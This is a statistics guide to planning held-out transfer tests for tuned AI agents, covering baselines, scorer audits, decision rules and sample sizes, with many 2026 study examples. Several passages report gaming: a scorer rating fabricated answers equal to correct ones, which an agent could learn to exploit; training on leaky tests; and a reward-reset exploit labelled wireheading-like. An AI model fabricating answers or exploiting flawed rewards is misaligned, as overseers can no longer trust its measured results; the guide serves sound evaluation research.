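Tasks from the same benchmark may not reveal every loss. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes a retail agent whose harness was tuned only for how the agent behaves on tasks it can't complete. The agent did no better than before on held-out tasks of that kind (8 of 32), and its success on ordinary tasks fell from 19 of 32 to 9 of 32. The researchers ran each task only once, but the drop is large.

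In *Regimes* (2026), a tuned agent still got all six held-out abstention questions right, but a sample that small is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%. The plan should therefore include enough cases of any ability it is meant to check.

### What the tuned agent has to beat

The primary comparison is normally between the tuned and untuned agents, but it can't show why the tuned agent improved. The other comparisons in this table test particular explanations.

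| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Untuned agent with an equal budget per task | The tuned agent simply spends more or tries more often |
| Equal-budget search without the evidence | Trying many versions and keeping the best works without the agent's experience |
| Neutral text | Any extra text changes the agent's behaviour |
| Irrelevant or shuffled experience | Any experience helps, whether or not it fits the task |
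| Human-written version | A person could do as well or better |
| Constant answer | The agent has learned to give the most common answer |

Matching budgets can remove an apparent advantage. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that, without access to the tests, sampling five solutions with the original harness and letting the model choose one scored 72.3%. The evolved harness scored 67.4%, and a single attempt with the original scored 68.2%. This comparison is a little unfair to a harness that transfers, because tuning is done once but the extra attempts are repeated on every new task. Counting the whole tuning budget against a handful of held-out tasks would be misleading in a transfer test, so it is better to match the budget per trial.

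Neutral text has mixed effects. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, gave nine model configurations a model-written guide to each kind of data-science task. The configurations passed 67.5% of tasks with the guide, 66.9% with an equally long guide to office supplies, and 68.3% with no guide. In *Beneath the Surface*, generic reminders to check tools and verify results made little difference to three agents' average success rates but lowered a fourth's from 69.9% to 65.7%. A tuned prompt could beat that reminder and still be worse than no prompt, so a test needs to compare the tuned agent with the untuned agent as well as with one given neutral text.

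In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) registered a rule of this kind for small coding models. A model given information about its errors had to beat first the untouched model and then a model given a placebo with the same layout but no relevant content. With four attempts at each of 40 hard cases, the models passed the public tests in 10 cases with the real information and 12 with the placebo, so under the rule İşcan could not credit the content.

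Including a human-written guide in the comparison shows how much room there was for improvement. Huang cites an earlier benchmark in which human-curated guides raised success by 16.2 points and model-written ones gave no overall benefit. Huang's own study had no human-written guide, so it can't show whether a good one would have produced a measurable benefit on its 56 tasks.

Comparing the agent with a constant answer matters when a few answers are much more common than the rest. Xu and Chen used GEPA to tune prompts for Qwen3-14B on the ageing questions, and the two best prompts raised accuracy from 20.3% to 54.0% and 54.5%. The best constant answer scored 53.9%. On the questions about ten-year survival, the tuned agents answered "Yes" at least 94% of the time. The gain over the 20.3% baseline was large and repeatable, but it gives little reason to think that the agent had learned to predict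 survival.

### Related, unrelated and shuffled experience in Minecraft

*MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience of one Minecraft task helps an agent with another. The agent practised on a source task and saved what it had learned. The researchers then reset the world and the agent's inventory, keeping only the saved experience, so that a leftover tool couldn't explain a later success.

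The experiment compared agents with no experience, related experience, unrelated experience, and related experience in shuffled order. The table gives the share of task stages completed, averaged over five random seeds.

| Target tasks | None | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting with a new wood | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Wooden tools | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Stone tools | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

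Agents with no experience did best with both kinds of tool. Those given unrelated or shuffled experience did about as badly as those given related experience, so if the drop is real, saved experience of any kind may have got in the way. From the first two columns alone, a reader might conclude that agents had learned the wrong lesson from related experience.

Five seeds are too few to settle whether related experience helps more than unrelated or shuffled experience. On the wood tasks, it beat the average of the other two by 5 points, with a 95% interval from −72 to +82. Removing one seed changes the difference to −19 points. The conditions also differed in computation. Every source run for the stone-tool tasks had 3,600 game steps, but the related runs averaged 24.8 calls to the planning model, compared with about 16 for the others.

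### Notes learned from failure traces

In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (November 2026), Mitra and Saluja combined several of these comparisons and registered every primary analysis in advance. They froze the weights of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and had a larger model write notes for its prompt. They wanted to know whether the notes would be better if the larger model could read traces (records) of the agent's failures.

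For customer-service tasks, the control was a search with the same writer, instructions, selection process, budget limits and development scores, but with a fixed sentence in place of the failure traces. For a separate set of tool-use tasks, the researchers also tried a neutral note telling the agent only that it could call functions and should handle each request.

| Test | Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) |
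|---|---|---|
| 2,997 customer-service decisions | Failure-based notes against matched search | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| The same decisions | Failure-based notes against standard harness | +10.5 (8.5 to 12.5) |
| 114 full conversations, four trials each | Failure-based notes against standard harness | −1.3 (−5.9 to 3.3) |
| 60 tool-use tasks for screening | Best single lesson on or off | +4.9 (1.9 to 8.0)* |
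| 240 held-out tool-use tasks | That lesson against standard harness | −0.31 (−3.65 to 3.12) |
| The same held-out tasks | Neutral note against standard harness | +4.5 (0.7 to 8.4) |

*A 90% credible interval, from a Bayesian model.

The failure traces' gain of 4.0 points on single decisions was statistically clear but below the 5 points the researchers had registered as worthwhile, although the interval includes larger gains. The matched search achieved about 60% of the total improvement without access to failures, so leaving it out would have made the gain from the traces look 2.6 times as large. Both writers had received the rules the agent was supposed to follow, so the result concerns how well a writer can phrase a known rule and provides little evidence about discovering a new one.

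In full conversations, the notes changed the agent's behaviour but did not demonstrably raise its success rate. The agent changed items before changing the address in six conversations without the notes and in none with them. The overall success rate was 81.6% with the notes and 82.9% with the standard harness.

For the tool-use tasks, a screening gate switched candidate lessons on and off at random and admitted only those with a credible gain and limited harm. None of the eight failure-based lessons passed. The only lesson that passed came from the search without traces, and was an instruction to look up the current directory when the agent didn't know it. Its estimated gain of 4.9 points became a loss of 0.31 points on held-out tasks, as we might expect if selection on noise had inflated the first estimate. The two writers were less evenly matched here, because only the search writer had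 the function documentation.

The neutral note did better than either set of lessons on the held-out tasks. Mitra and Saluja had registered the comparison between the note and the standard harness as descriptive, without a correction for multiple tests, and they noticed the note's lead over the lessons only afterwards. That lead needs a fresh test, but it is a good reason to include a neutral note in future plans.

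They also report several deviations. For example, they replaced the registered writer before there were any results, and they reran screening data after a folder was lost. They don't claim that the lessons have no effect in conversations or on tool-use tasks, because the intervals include effects of a few points in either direction.

### Auditing the scorer

Many of the tool-use tasks in that study had faulty scoring. Two model-based reviewers examined all 300 screening and held-out tasks without seeing any of the agent's runs. They called a task defective if a plausible, natural response would clearly get the wrong verdict. The researchers froze the list of defective tasks before looking at the outcomes. It included 146 of the 240 held-out tasks, and almost all of the defects caused correct responses to fail.

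On the 94 remaining tasks, both sets of lessons scored about 6 points below the standard harness, whereas on all 240 they had been roughly level with it. The neutral note's gain fell to 3.4 points, with an interval that included zero. The team had registered the official scores as primary, with the audited scores beside them, so it couldn't choose between the two afterwards. The two reviewers, both models, agreed closely but could share a mistake, so a person should check at least a sample.

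An audit should look for false passes as well as false failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs, but the benchmarks had marked them all as failures, so it could not find false passes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) fed prepared answers to one benchmark's scorer, which gave a fabricated answer the same score as a correct one, 0.980. An agent tuned against such a scorer could learn to fabricate answers.

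Prepared answers take very little effort to test, so the team can try correct, wrong and invented ones before registering the plan, and repair or remove any task whose scorer misgrades them. After the run, someone who doesn't know which agent produced each trial can check a random sample of passes and failures from both agents. The plan should fix the size of this sample and state whether corrected scores can change the verdict.

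## Writing the decision rule

A decision rule turns the result of the held-out run into a verdict. It has four parts: an estimate of the gain, a method for calculating the interval around it, a smallest worthwhile gain, and a verdict for every place the interval could fall. If the team leaves any of these open, it can still choose the verdict after seeing the result.

### The four parts

The estimate is usually the average paired difference between the tuned agent and the baseline, as defined in the primary metric.

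The interval often comes from the bootstrap, in which a program draws tasks at random from the held-out set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average gain. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. The plan has to specify what the program draws. If the claim is about new families of tasks, the program should draw whole families, because tasks in the same family tend to succeed or fail together. Drawing individual trials would usually make the interval too narrow.

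The smallest worthwhile gain should be based on what a success is worth. Suppose the tuned agent costs 10 cents more per trial and each extra success is worth two dollars. The agent must then succeed on at least five more trials in every hundred to cover its added cost, so the smallest worthwhile gain is 5 percentage points.

The last part is a table of verdicts. This one uses a smallest worthwhile gain of 5 points.

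| 95% interval | Example | Verdict | What the team can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end at least 5 | 6 to 12 | Transfer | The gain is large enough to matter |
| Lower end above 0 but below 5, upper end at least 5 | 2 to 9 | Transfer | There is a gain, but it may be too small to matter |
| Lower end above 0, upper end below 5 | 1 to 4 | No worthwhile transfer | There is a gain, but it is too small to matter |
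| Lower end 0 or less, upper end at least 5 | −3 to 8 | Inconclusive | Nothing about transfer |
| Lower end 0 or less, upper end from 0 to below 5 | −4 to 3 | No worthwhile transfer | Any gain is too small to matter |
| Upper end below 0 | −9 to −2 | No worthwhile transfer | Tuning made the agent worse on these tasks |

Every possible interval belongs in exactly one row.

### A gain above zero can be too small to matter

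"Significantly above zero" means only that the interval excludes zero. With enough tasks, even a gain of half a point would qualify. Some plans therefore also require the estimate to reach the smallest worthwhile gain, and the strictest require the lower end of the interval to reach it. The next table shows how often an agent would pass each version of the rule if the standard error were 2 points and the smallest worthwhile gain were 5 points.

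| True gain | Interval above 0 | Interval above 0 and estimate at least 5 | Whole interval at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 32% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 98% | 93% | 32% |
| 11 | over 99% | over 99% | 85% |

If the rule requires only an estimate of at least 5 points, an agent with a true gain just below 5 passes nearly half the time. Only the strictest version of the rule supports the claim that the gain is at least 5 points, and an agent usually needs a true gain well above 5 to pass it.

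Adding tasks makes the weakest version of the rule easier to pass without making the gain more useful. If the standard error were 1 point, a true gain of 3 points would be significant 85% of the time. In Mitra and Saluja's failure notes, a gain of 4.0 points was clear but still fell short of the registered threshold of 5.

### What a non-significant result shows

Suppose two teams each measure a gain of 1 point. The first team's standard error is 2 points, which gives an interval from −2.9 to 4.9. The second team's is 4 points, which gives an interval from −6.8 to 8.8. Neither result is significant, but only the first team has ruled out a gain of 5 points.

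Lakens (2017) writes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often take a non-significant result to mean that an effect is absent. No ordinary test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a test can show that any difference is too small to matter in practice.

To do this, the team starts from the opposite assumption, that the tuned agent really does gain at least 5 points, and checks whether the data contradict it:

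z = (estimate − smallest worthwhile gain) / standard error

For the first team this is (1 − 5) / 2 = −2. If the true gain were 5, a value this low or lower would occur about 2.3% of the time, so the team can reject the hypothesis of a worthwhile gain. For the second team it is −1. A value that low or lower would occur about 16% of the time, so the result is inconclusive.

Lakens recommends two one-sided tests, one to reject effects above the upper limit and one to reject effects below a matching lower limit. A team needs both tests to claim that two agents perform about equally well, but only the first to rule out worthwhile transfer.

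*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) applies this logic to whether faulty tests harm the coding models trained on them. The researchers trained some models against tests that let wrong programs pass and others against repaired tests. Before collecting any pilot data, they set a limit of 1.5 points on the harm they would accept. On 292 held-out tasks, the upper bound on the loss was below that limit. They describe this as a bound on the effect and do not claim that the effect is zero.

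They also checked that both groups had improved on the starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on one set of tasks. If neither group had learned anything, the gap between them would also have been small. A transfer test can mislead in the same way. If a broken scorer marks every trial as failed, the difference between the agents will be exactly zero, with no apparent uncertainty. The plan should therefore allow a negative verdict only if some agent has shown that the tasks can be solved and that the scorer accepts a correct solution.

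#### A missing negative verdict

Many plans provide for success and leave everything else vague. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports a preregistered repeat of a comparison between two prompts for an agent that chooses what to measure. The researchers fixed three readings in advance:

- If the average difference was positive and its interval excluded zero, the result replicated.
- If the average was positive but the interval included zero, "direction holds, not significant".
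- If the average was zero or negative, the result did not replicate.

The original difference was 0.070. In the repeat, with 119 usable pairs, it was 0.008, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.052. Under the registered rule, the direction held. But the upper end of the interval was below 0.06, the smallest effect the study was designed to detect, so a rule with an equivalence branch would have rejected a difference that large. The researchers also report this, but the registered verdict makes a near-zero result sound mildly encouraging.

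It helps to write the unwelcome verdicts first. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) included null and adverse outcomes in each plan before there were any results, and two of the verdicts it reports were unwelcome.

### Rules for several targets

If a team tests transfer to web, coding and data-analysis tasks, it must decide how to combine the three results into one verdict. It can require a gain on all three types of task, require a gain on at least one, or average the results.

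**All targets must pass.** This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because a single failure blocks the claim. However, it can miss real transfer. If tuning helps on all three targets and each test independently has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that all three pass is only 51%.

In *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use standard physics formulas in conditions where the formulas no longer hold. To pass, each of 16 model configurations had to show a large effect on both the researchers' own problems and benchmark problems. Fifteen passed the first requirement, but only one passed both. On the benchmark, five had an effect above the required 15 points, but with only 38 problems of the relevant kind, four of those five intervals included zero. Pooling the configurations on 54 new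 problems showed a clear effect of 12.7 points (4.4 to 21.3). The low pass count was due more to the small benchmark and high threshold than to an absence of the effect.

The decision rule may declare success if any one target passes. With three targets, if tuning does nothing and each independent test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false success is 14%. The plan has to correct for this, and the claim should name only the targets that passed.

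A **pooled average** gives one test and usually the narrowest interval, but a large gain on one target can hide a loss on another. For example, changes of 12, 0 and −3 points average to a gain of 3. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), which studies when a reasoning model can safely stop early, gives each set of mathematics problems equal weight so that a stopping rule can't pass by doing well only on the dominant set. Equal weights reduce this problem, but only separate results for each target will reveal a loss. The researchers had also promised not to relax their pass marks, and when no stopping rule met the most conservative one, they reported that as the finding.

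#### A Holm correction on three p-values

The Holm correction limits the chance of any false success to 5% across a group of tests. Suppose the three targets have p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. The team sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by 3, the next with 0.05 divided by 2, and the last with 0.05. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

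| Target | p-value | Limit | Adjusted p-value | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.012 | 0.0167 | 3 × 0.012 = 0.036 | Yes |
| Coding | 0.030 | 0.025 | 2 × 0.030 = 0.060 | No |
| Data analysis | 0.040 | None, because testing has stopped | 0.060 | No |

An equivalent way to report the result is to give each target's adjusted p-value, and a target passes if that value is below 0.05. The last adjusted p-value would be 0.040, but it can't be smaller than the one before it, so it rises to 0.060.

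If tuning has no effect on two of the three targets, at most one target can have passed before the first false success, so the limit at that point is at most 0.025. Each of the two unaffected targets has at most a 2.5% chance of passing at that limit, so the chance of any false success is at most 5%.

Under an all-must-pass rule, the same three p-values would have supported a claim of transfer to all three targets, because each is below 0.05. This rule can use the full 5% limit for each target because it doesn't allow a claim of success on only one or two. A team that chooses between the rules after seeing the p-values can use the full 5% limit when all three targets pass and still claim success on one or two when they don't, which neither rule allows on its own.

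A correction for multiple tests can also make success impossible. The leaky-tests study had five training seeds per group, and its exact test flips the signs of five paired differences. This can be done in 32 ways, so the one-sided p-value can never be below 1/32, or 0.031. If a plan applied a Holm correction to three such tests, the smallest possible adjusted p-value would be 0.094, so no test could pass at the 0.05 threshold.

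### Conditions that can veto success

A tuned agent can do better on new tasks and still be a bad replacement for the original. The plan can therefore block a positive verdict if the agent causes harm or gets worse at work it used to do well.

The wording of a veto determines whether an agent passes when the data are inconclusive. A plan could block success only if the data prove a loss of more than 3 points on the original tasks, or unless they rule out such a loss. With 32 original tasks, each run once by each agent, the interval for the change can extend about 25 points on either side of the estimate. Requiring proof of a loss would therefore let most damaged agents through, while requiring proof of safety would block nearly all agents. Requiring proof of safety suits serious harms, provided the team runs enough trials to make that proof possible. Even after 100 independent trials with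 no harmful actions, the true rate could still be about 3%.

Ran and colleagues' decision rule included a veto, which one of their results triggered. They gave some models an extra reward for correctly judging whether a standard formula applied. Qwen3-8B's judgement on held-out problems improved by 25.3 points more with the extra reward than without it, which exceeded the required 20. But the rule also required the two versions' accuracy to be within 3 points of each other, and it wasn't, so the researchers reported the gain without declaring success.

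Evidence of a gain still stands after a veto, so a veto should have its own verdict, such as "transfer with an unacceptable loss". A veto can't create a false success, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. But each extra veto adds a chance of blocking a good agent through bad luck, so a plan should have only a few.

### The searched-rewards study

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used most of these elements in a small reinforcement learning experiment. The agents learn to move around simple grid worlds, collecting keys and opening doors. They get a reward for completing the task, but success is rare at first, so Metoyer searched for an extra reward that would help them learn. Metoyer trained new agents from scratch for each final test, so the tests measured whether a reward chosen on two tasks would also help agents learn a third.

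The extra reward works like a set of appetites. An agent has four needs, which it satisfies by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing something. Each need h has a weight w, and total need is

V = Σ wₖ · hₖ²

The extra reward at each step is the drop in V. Each need also has a refill rate and a relief, which is how much one event reduces the need. A candidate reward is therefore a set of twelve numbers.

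#### The locked protocol and the choice of tasks

Metoyer posted the search protocol in a public repository on 28 October 2026, before running any searches. The protocol specified the rule for choosing winners and every confirmatory test in the final evaluation. Later amendments covered budgets, infrastructure and descriptive measures, but did not change any registered test.

An earlier protocol had set a difficulty window for the held-out task. Each agent's score was its success rate averaged over all of training, from 0 to 1, so agents that learned sooner scored higher. A candidate task qualified if the better of two simple baselines scored between 0.05 and 0.85. Of four candidates, one was too easy (0.961) and two were too hard (0.045 and 0.008). The fourth, a corridor of rooms with a locked door, scored 0.053 and became the held-out task. It barely qualified, and with five seeds per baseline,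 the difference between 0.053 and the rejected task's 0.045 could easily be chance. The fixed rule still prevented Metoyer from choosing the task that made the searched reward look best.

#### The finalists' fall on fresh seeds

Metoyer ran two searches of 120 candidates each. One used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates on regions where earlier candidates did well, and the other picked candidates at random. During the search, Metoyer ran each candidate on three seeds per training task, then ran the top three from each method on ten fresh seeds per task.

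| Search method | Scores during the search | Scores of the same rewards on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

Every CMA-ES finalist's score fell and every random-search finalist's score rose, which reversed the order of the two groups. Selection on noise could explain the lower scores but not the higher ones. Metoyer suggests that the fresh seeds may have differed in difficulty, but didn't test this. The protocol chose each method's winner by its score on fresh seeds, and the final evaluation used 20 more seeds not used in that choice.

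#### Hits and meaningful improvements

The rule counted a comparison as a hit if its Holm-adjusted p-value was below 0.05, and as a meaningful improvement if the average gain was also at least 0.05. The p-value comes from a test that compares every run with one reward against every run with the other and counts the wins.

| Task | CMA-ES reward compared with | Gain | Adjusted p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
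| Held-out corridor | No extra reward | +0.452 | 0.00001 | Meaningful |
| Held-out corridor | Novelty reward | +0.393 | under 0.00001 | Meaningful |
| Held-out corridor | Random-search reward | +0.159 | 0.00015 | Meaningful |
| Training task 1 | No extra reward | +0.551 | under 0.00001 | Meaningful |
| Training task 1 | Novelty reward | +0.234 | 0.00001 | Meaningful |
| Training task 1 | Random-search reward | −0.031 | 0.981 | Miss |
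| Training task 2 | No extra reward | +0.346 | 0.00002 | Meaningful |
| Training task 2 | Novelty reward | +0.342 | 0.00002 | Meaningful |
| Training task 2 | Random-search reward | +0.055 | 0.383 | Miss |

All three held-out comparisons passed. The rule applied the 0.05 threshold to the average gain, not to the interval, but all three would also have passed the strictest version. The interval for the smallest held-out gain, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is roughly 0.08 to 0.24.

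The decision rule counted two quite different results as misses. On the first training task, the interval is about −0.065 to +0.003, which rules out a worthwhile gain over the random-search reward. On the second, it is about −0.05 to +0.16, which is inconclusive. Metoyer says that a miss doesn't prove the rewards equivalent, and the plan had no verdict for equivalence.

The passes also depend on the metric. Metoyer counted a task as solved if an agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training. On the held-out task, the CMA-ES reward led to 4 solutions in 20 runs, while the three rewards it beat led to none. An exploratory test of 4 against 0 gave p = 0.053, so every held-out comparison would have failed if solutions had been the primary metric. The reward clearly helped agents make progress, but few of them mastered the task.

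#### The stronger reference and the failed resistance test

An older, hand-designed reward did much better than the searched reward on the held-out task, solving it in all 20 runs and scoring 0.768 against 0.457. It had an advantage on this task because its pickup need responded only to keys and its opening need only to the locked door. On the second training task, where it used general events, it scored 0.073 against 0.349. Metoyer had registered it as a descriptive reference, so its result couldn't change the verdict. The result does limit the claim, since the searched reward transferred better than the general-purpose alternatives but worse than a reward set up to respond to the objects that mattered in the task.

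The final test added a free action that reset all four needs to zero and immediately gave the agent whatever reward was available from them. Metoyer calculated from the frozen weights that this action would be attractive and registered the prediction that learning would collapse. Learning did collapse, and the score on the first training task fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents achieved with no extra reward.

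This failure counts as a hit under the protocol because the registered prediction was collapse. A reader counting hits could mistake it for good news, so naming verdicts after what they mean for the agent is safer. If the plan had required the agent to resist this exploit, the three held-out passes would not have been enough for success.

A descriptive label in the same test had a badly chosen threshold. The rule applied the label "wireheading-like" (exploiting the reward instead of doing the task) if performance was low enough and agents pressed reset more than once per episode. But failing episodes are so long that an agent acting at random would also press reset more than once. Running a random agent through the rule beforehand would have exposed the problem.

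The transfer test compares one reward from each search method on a single held-out task, so it can't show which method is better in general.

### Three shorter cases

#### Physics formulas

Ran and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on some physical mechanisms and tested them on others. They registered their criterion for transfer as a rise in accuracy of at least 15 points on held-out problems where the standard formula fails, with the interval for that rise above zero. The standard formula fails, for example, on a problem that asks for the warming effect of doubling carbon dioxide. It is linear and works for small increases, but here it gives 5.35 watts per square metre when the correct answer is 3.71.

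Qwen3-8B did not pass in any version of the training, with gains of 2 to 9 points. Qwen3.5-9B passed in four of five versions with its first training seed, but in only three after a second seed was added. The paper reports these results separately, which is informative, but a plan that needs one verdict per model should specify how many versions must pass.

The researchers also registered a two-sided equivalence rule. The accuracy of a model given the correct formula had to be within 10 points of its accuracy on ordinary problems, and the whole interval for the difference had to fit inside that range. Six of 16 configurations met this rule. For the others, the researchers reported the numbers without claiming a difference. They called another hypothesis untestable because one group had fewer than three observations. A transfer plan needs a similar verdict for runs that produce too little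 valid data.

#### An embodied agent's memory

In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) studied a simulated robot arm controlled by a language model. A teacher agent looked up lessons from its own past attempts, and Tu trained student models on its behaviour. The main hypothesis was that students would do better if their training text included those lessons and the teacher's reasoning, not just its actions. Success required a gain of at least 10 points and a p-value below 0.020. A falsification clause committed Tu to withdrawing the claim if the test failed.

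The students succeeded in 26 and 25 of 100 episodes, a gain of 1 point with an interval from −11 to +13. Tu withdrew the claim but didn't call it false, because the interval still included the 10-point gain the test was meant to detect. The plan also contradicted itself, because with 100 episodes per group, a gain had to be about 14 points to be significant. An observed gain of exactly 10 points would have met the size requirement but failed the significance test.

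The p-value limit was 0.020 because Tu had split a total of 0.060 unequally among four tests, which is simpler than a Holm correction. The p-value for another of the four was well below its limit of 0.010. A student that could look up the lessons while working succeeded in 49 episodes, 23 more than the student trained on lessons and reasoning.

#### Errors in longer tasks

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, asked whether a model makes more mistakes on the same steps when they belong to a longer task. In the main version, each step is a small calculation that uses the previous answer. In all four experiments, doubling the task's length made the model less accurate on the steps both lengths shared. Three experiments compared 24 steps with 48, and the fourth, on a second model, compared 48 with 96.

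One check required accuracy to fall both when the task grew from 24 to 36 steps and when it grew from 36 to 48. The second fall was 3.4 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.047 and a 95% interval from −0.3 to 7.2. The check passed by the p-value but would have failed by the interval, so a plan has to specify which one it will use.

A later experiment tested whether length had a larger effect on these linked calculations, where each step depends on the last, than on independent ones. Zhao planned to judge this on two scales, the success rate and the logit (the logarithm of the odds of success). The effect was 5.9 points larger for linked calculations on the success rate (0.4 to 11.3), but clearly smaller on the logit.

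The independent calculations started at 99.9% success and fell by 3.6 points, which multiplied the odds of failure by roughly 40. In an earlier experiment, the linked calculations fell from 87% to 72%, a much larger drop in points, but this multiplied the odds of failure by less than three. Both results are correct, but the decision table had no entry for opposite signs, so Zhao called the comparison inconclusive and did not claim that dependence makes the effect worse.

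Two scales with three possible results each (above zero, below zero or unclear) give nine combinations, and the plan needs a verdict for each. Making one scale primary reduces these to three. Before registering the plan, the team can also write the rule as a short program and run it on invented results, including missing data, to find any combination without a verdict.

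## Setting the minimum number of trials, tasks and tuning runs

A test that is too small will usually end as "inconclusive", even with a good decision rule. The plan therefore sets trial floors, the minimum amounts of valid data required before anyone applies the rule. It needs more than one floor because a test can include repeats at four levels, and the repeats at each level average out a different source of random variation.

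| Level | What changes between repeats | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per task | The agent's own random choices | The tuned agent is better at these exact tasks |
| Tasks per family | The particular problem | The gain holds for new tasks in these families |
| Families of tasks | The kind of problem | The gain holds for new families |
| Tuning runs | The agent that the tuning loop happens to produce | The tuning method reliably produces agents that transfer |

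A large number of trials, tasks or tuning runs can't make up for too few of the others. For example, ten thousand trials on one task show which agent is better at that task but almost nothing about how the agents compare on other tasks.

The minimum number of tuning runs depends on the claim. One run is enough for a claim about one frozen agent, because that agent is the one people will use. The team needs several runs to claim that a tuning method produces agents that transfer, because the method would produce a different agent next time.

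### The standard error of a paired gain

Suppose both agents attempt n tasks, k times each. On a given task, the tuned agent succeeds with probability p and the baseline with probability q. The result of one trial has variance p(1 − p) for the tuned agent and q(1 − q) for the baseline. Averaging k trials divides each variance by k, so the measured gain on that task has a chance error with variance

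[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / k

Let v be the within-task variance averaged over all tasks and both agents. The expression above is then 2v/k on average. The value of v ranges from 0, if each agent always gets the same result on the same task, to 0.25, if every trial is a coin flip.

The true gain, p − q, also differs between tasks, because tuning may help a lot on one and do harm on another. Let t be the standard deviation of these true gains. If the n tasks are a random sample of the kind of task in the claim, the two variances add, and averaging over n tasks divides the total by n:

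SE = √( (2v/k + t²) / n )

The minimum detectable effect is again 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 95% interval and 0.84 for an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero.

This table gives the minimum detectable effect in percentage points when v is 0.13 and t is 20 points.

| Tasks | 1 trial each | 3 trials each | 10 trials each | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 26.7 | 17.3 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
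| 100 | 15.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 300 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Running more trials per task reduces only the 2v/k part, so it soon stops helping. With 100 tasks, no number of trials will reliably detect a gain of 5 points. Adding tasks reduces both parts. Running 1,000 tasks once each takes as many trials as running 100 tasks ten times each, but it can detect a gain of 4.8 points instead of 7.2.

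Repeats are still worthwhile when tasks are scarce, and at least two trials per task are necessary to estimate v at all.

Miller advises against reducing v by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, every probability becomes 0 or 1, which removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them. Lowering the temperature also produces a different agent from the one in the claim.

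#### From the formula to a floor

Solving for n gives the number of tasks needed to detect a gain of δ:

n = 7.84 · (2v/k + t²) / δ²

With the same v and t and a smallest worthwhile gain of 5 points, a team needs about 940 tasks run once, 400 run three times or 210 run ten times. These sample sizes also give an 80% chance of ruling out a worthwhile gain when the true gain is zero, so the same minimum works for both verdicts.

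A team can estimate v by running the baseline twice on development tasks. Two attempts at a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the estimate of v is half the share of tasks whose result changes between the runs. The team can estimate t by running both agents on validation tasks, calculating the variance of the measured gains across tasks, and subtracting 2v/k. Both estimates come from tasks that may differ from the held-out ones, so rounding them up is sensible.

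Someone should also check the arithmetic. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned experiment with 288 paired situations from 144 tasks, each run three times per condition. An early draft gave the minimum detectable effect as 4 to 5 points, but the paper corrects this to 8 to 10. The design can therefore show the direction of a large effect, but it is too small to test the 5-point equivalence margins in the plan.

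The formula is also too optimistic when few tasks change result. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports a comparison on 60 tasks using an exact test. Even if no task got worse, six had to improve for the result to be significant, so the smallest significant gain was 10 percentage points. A true gain of 5 points would have produced a significant result only 8% of the time, and by the paper's calculation, detecting it reliably would have required 157 tasks.

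### How much a repeated trial is worth

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks rather than between repeated trials of the same task. For paired gains it is

ρ = t² / (t² + 2v)

If both agents run k trials on each of n tasks, the nk pairs of trials contain as much information as

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

pairs from separate tasks. Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. When ρ is 0, every repeat counts in full. When ρ is 1, repeats add nothing.

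This effect was large in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which tested several models on 36 programming tasks with 13 repeats of each. The original power calculation covered the number of pairs of trials but not the number of tasks. The design effect was between 2.4 and 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome, so 468 pairs were equivalent to between 38 and 195 independent pairs. The paper acknowledges that more tasks would have increased the power but more repeats would not.

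Published intraclass correlations usually describe one agent's scores, not one agent's gain over another. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two search agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning questions. The correlation ranged from 0.30, for the weaker agent on the hardest questions, to 0.77. A team can't use these figures directly in the formula for a paired gain, because they include differences in difficulty that affect both agents alike, which pairing removes.

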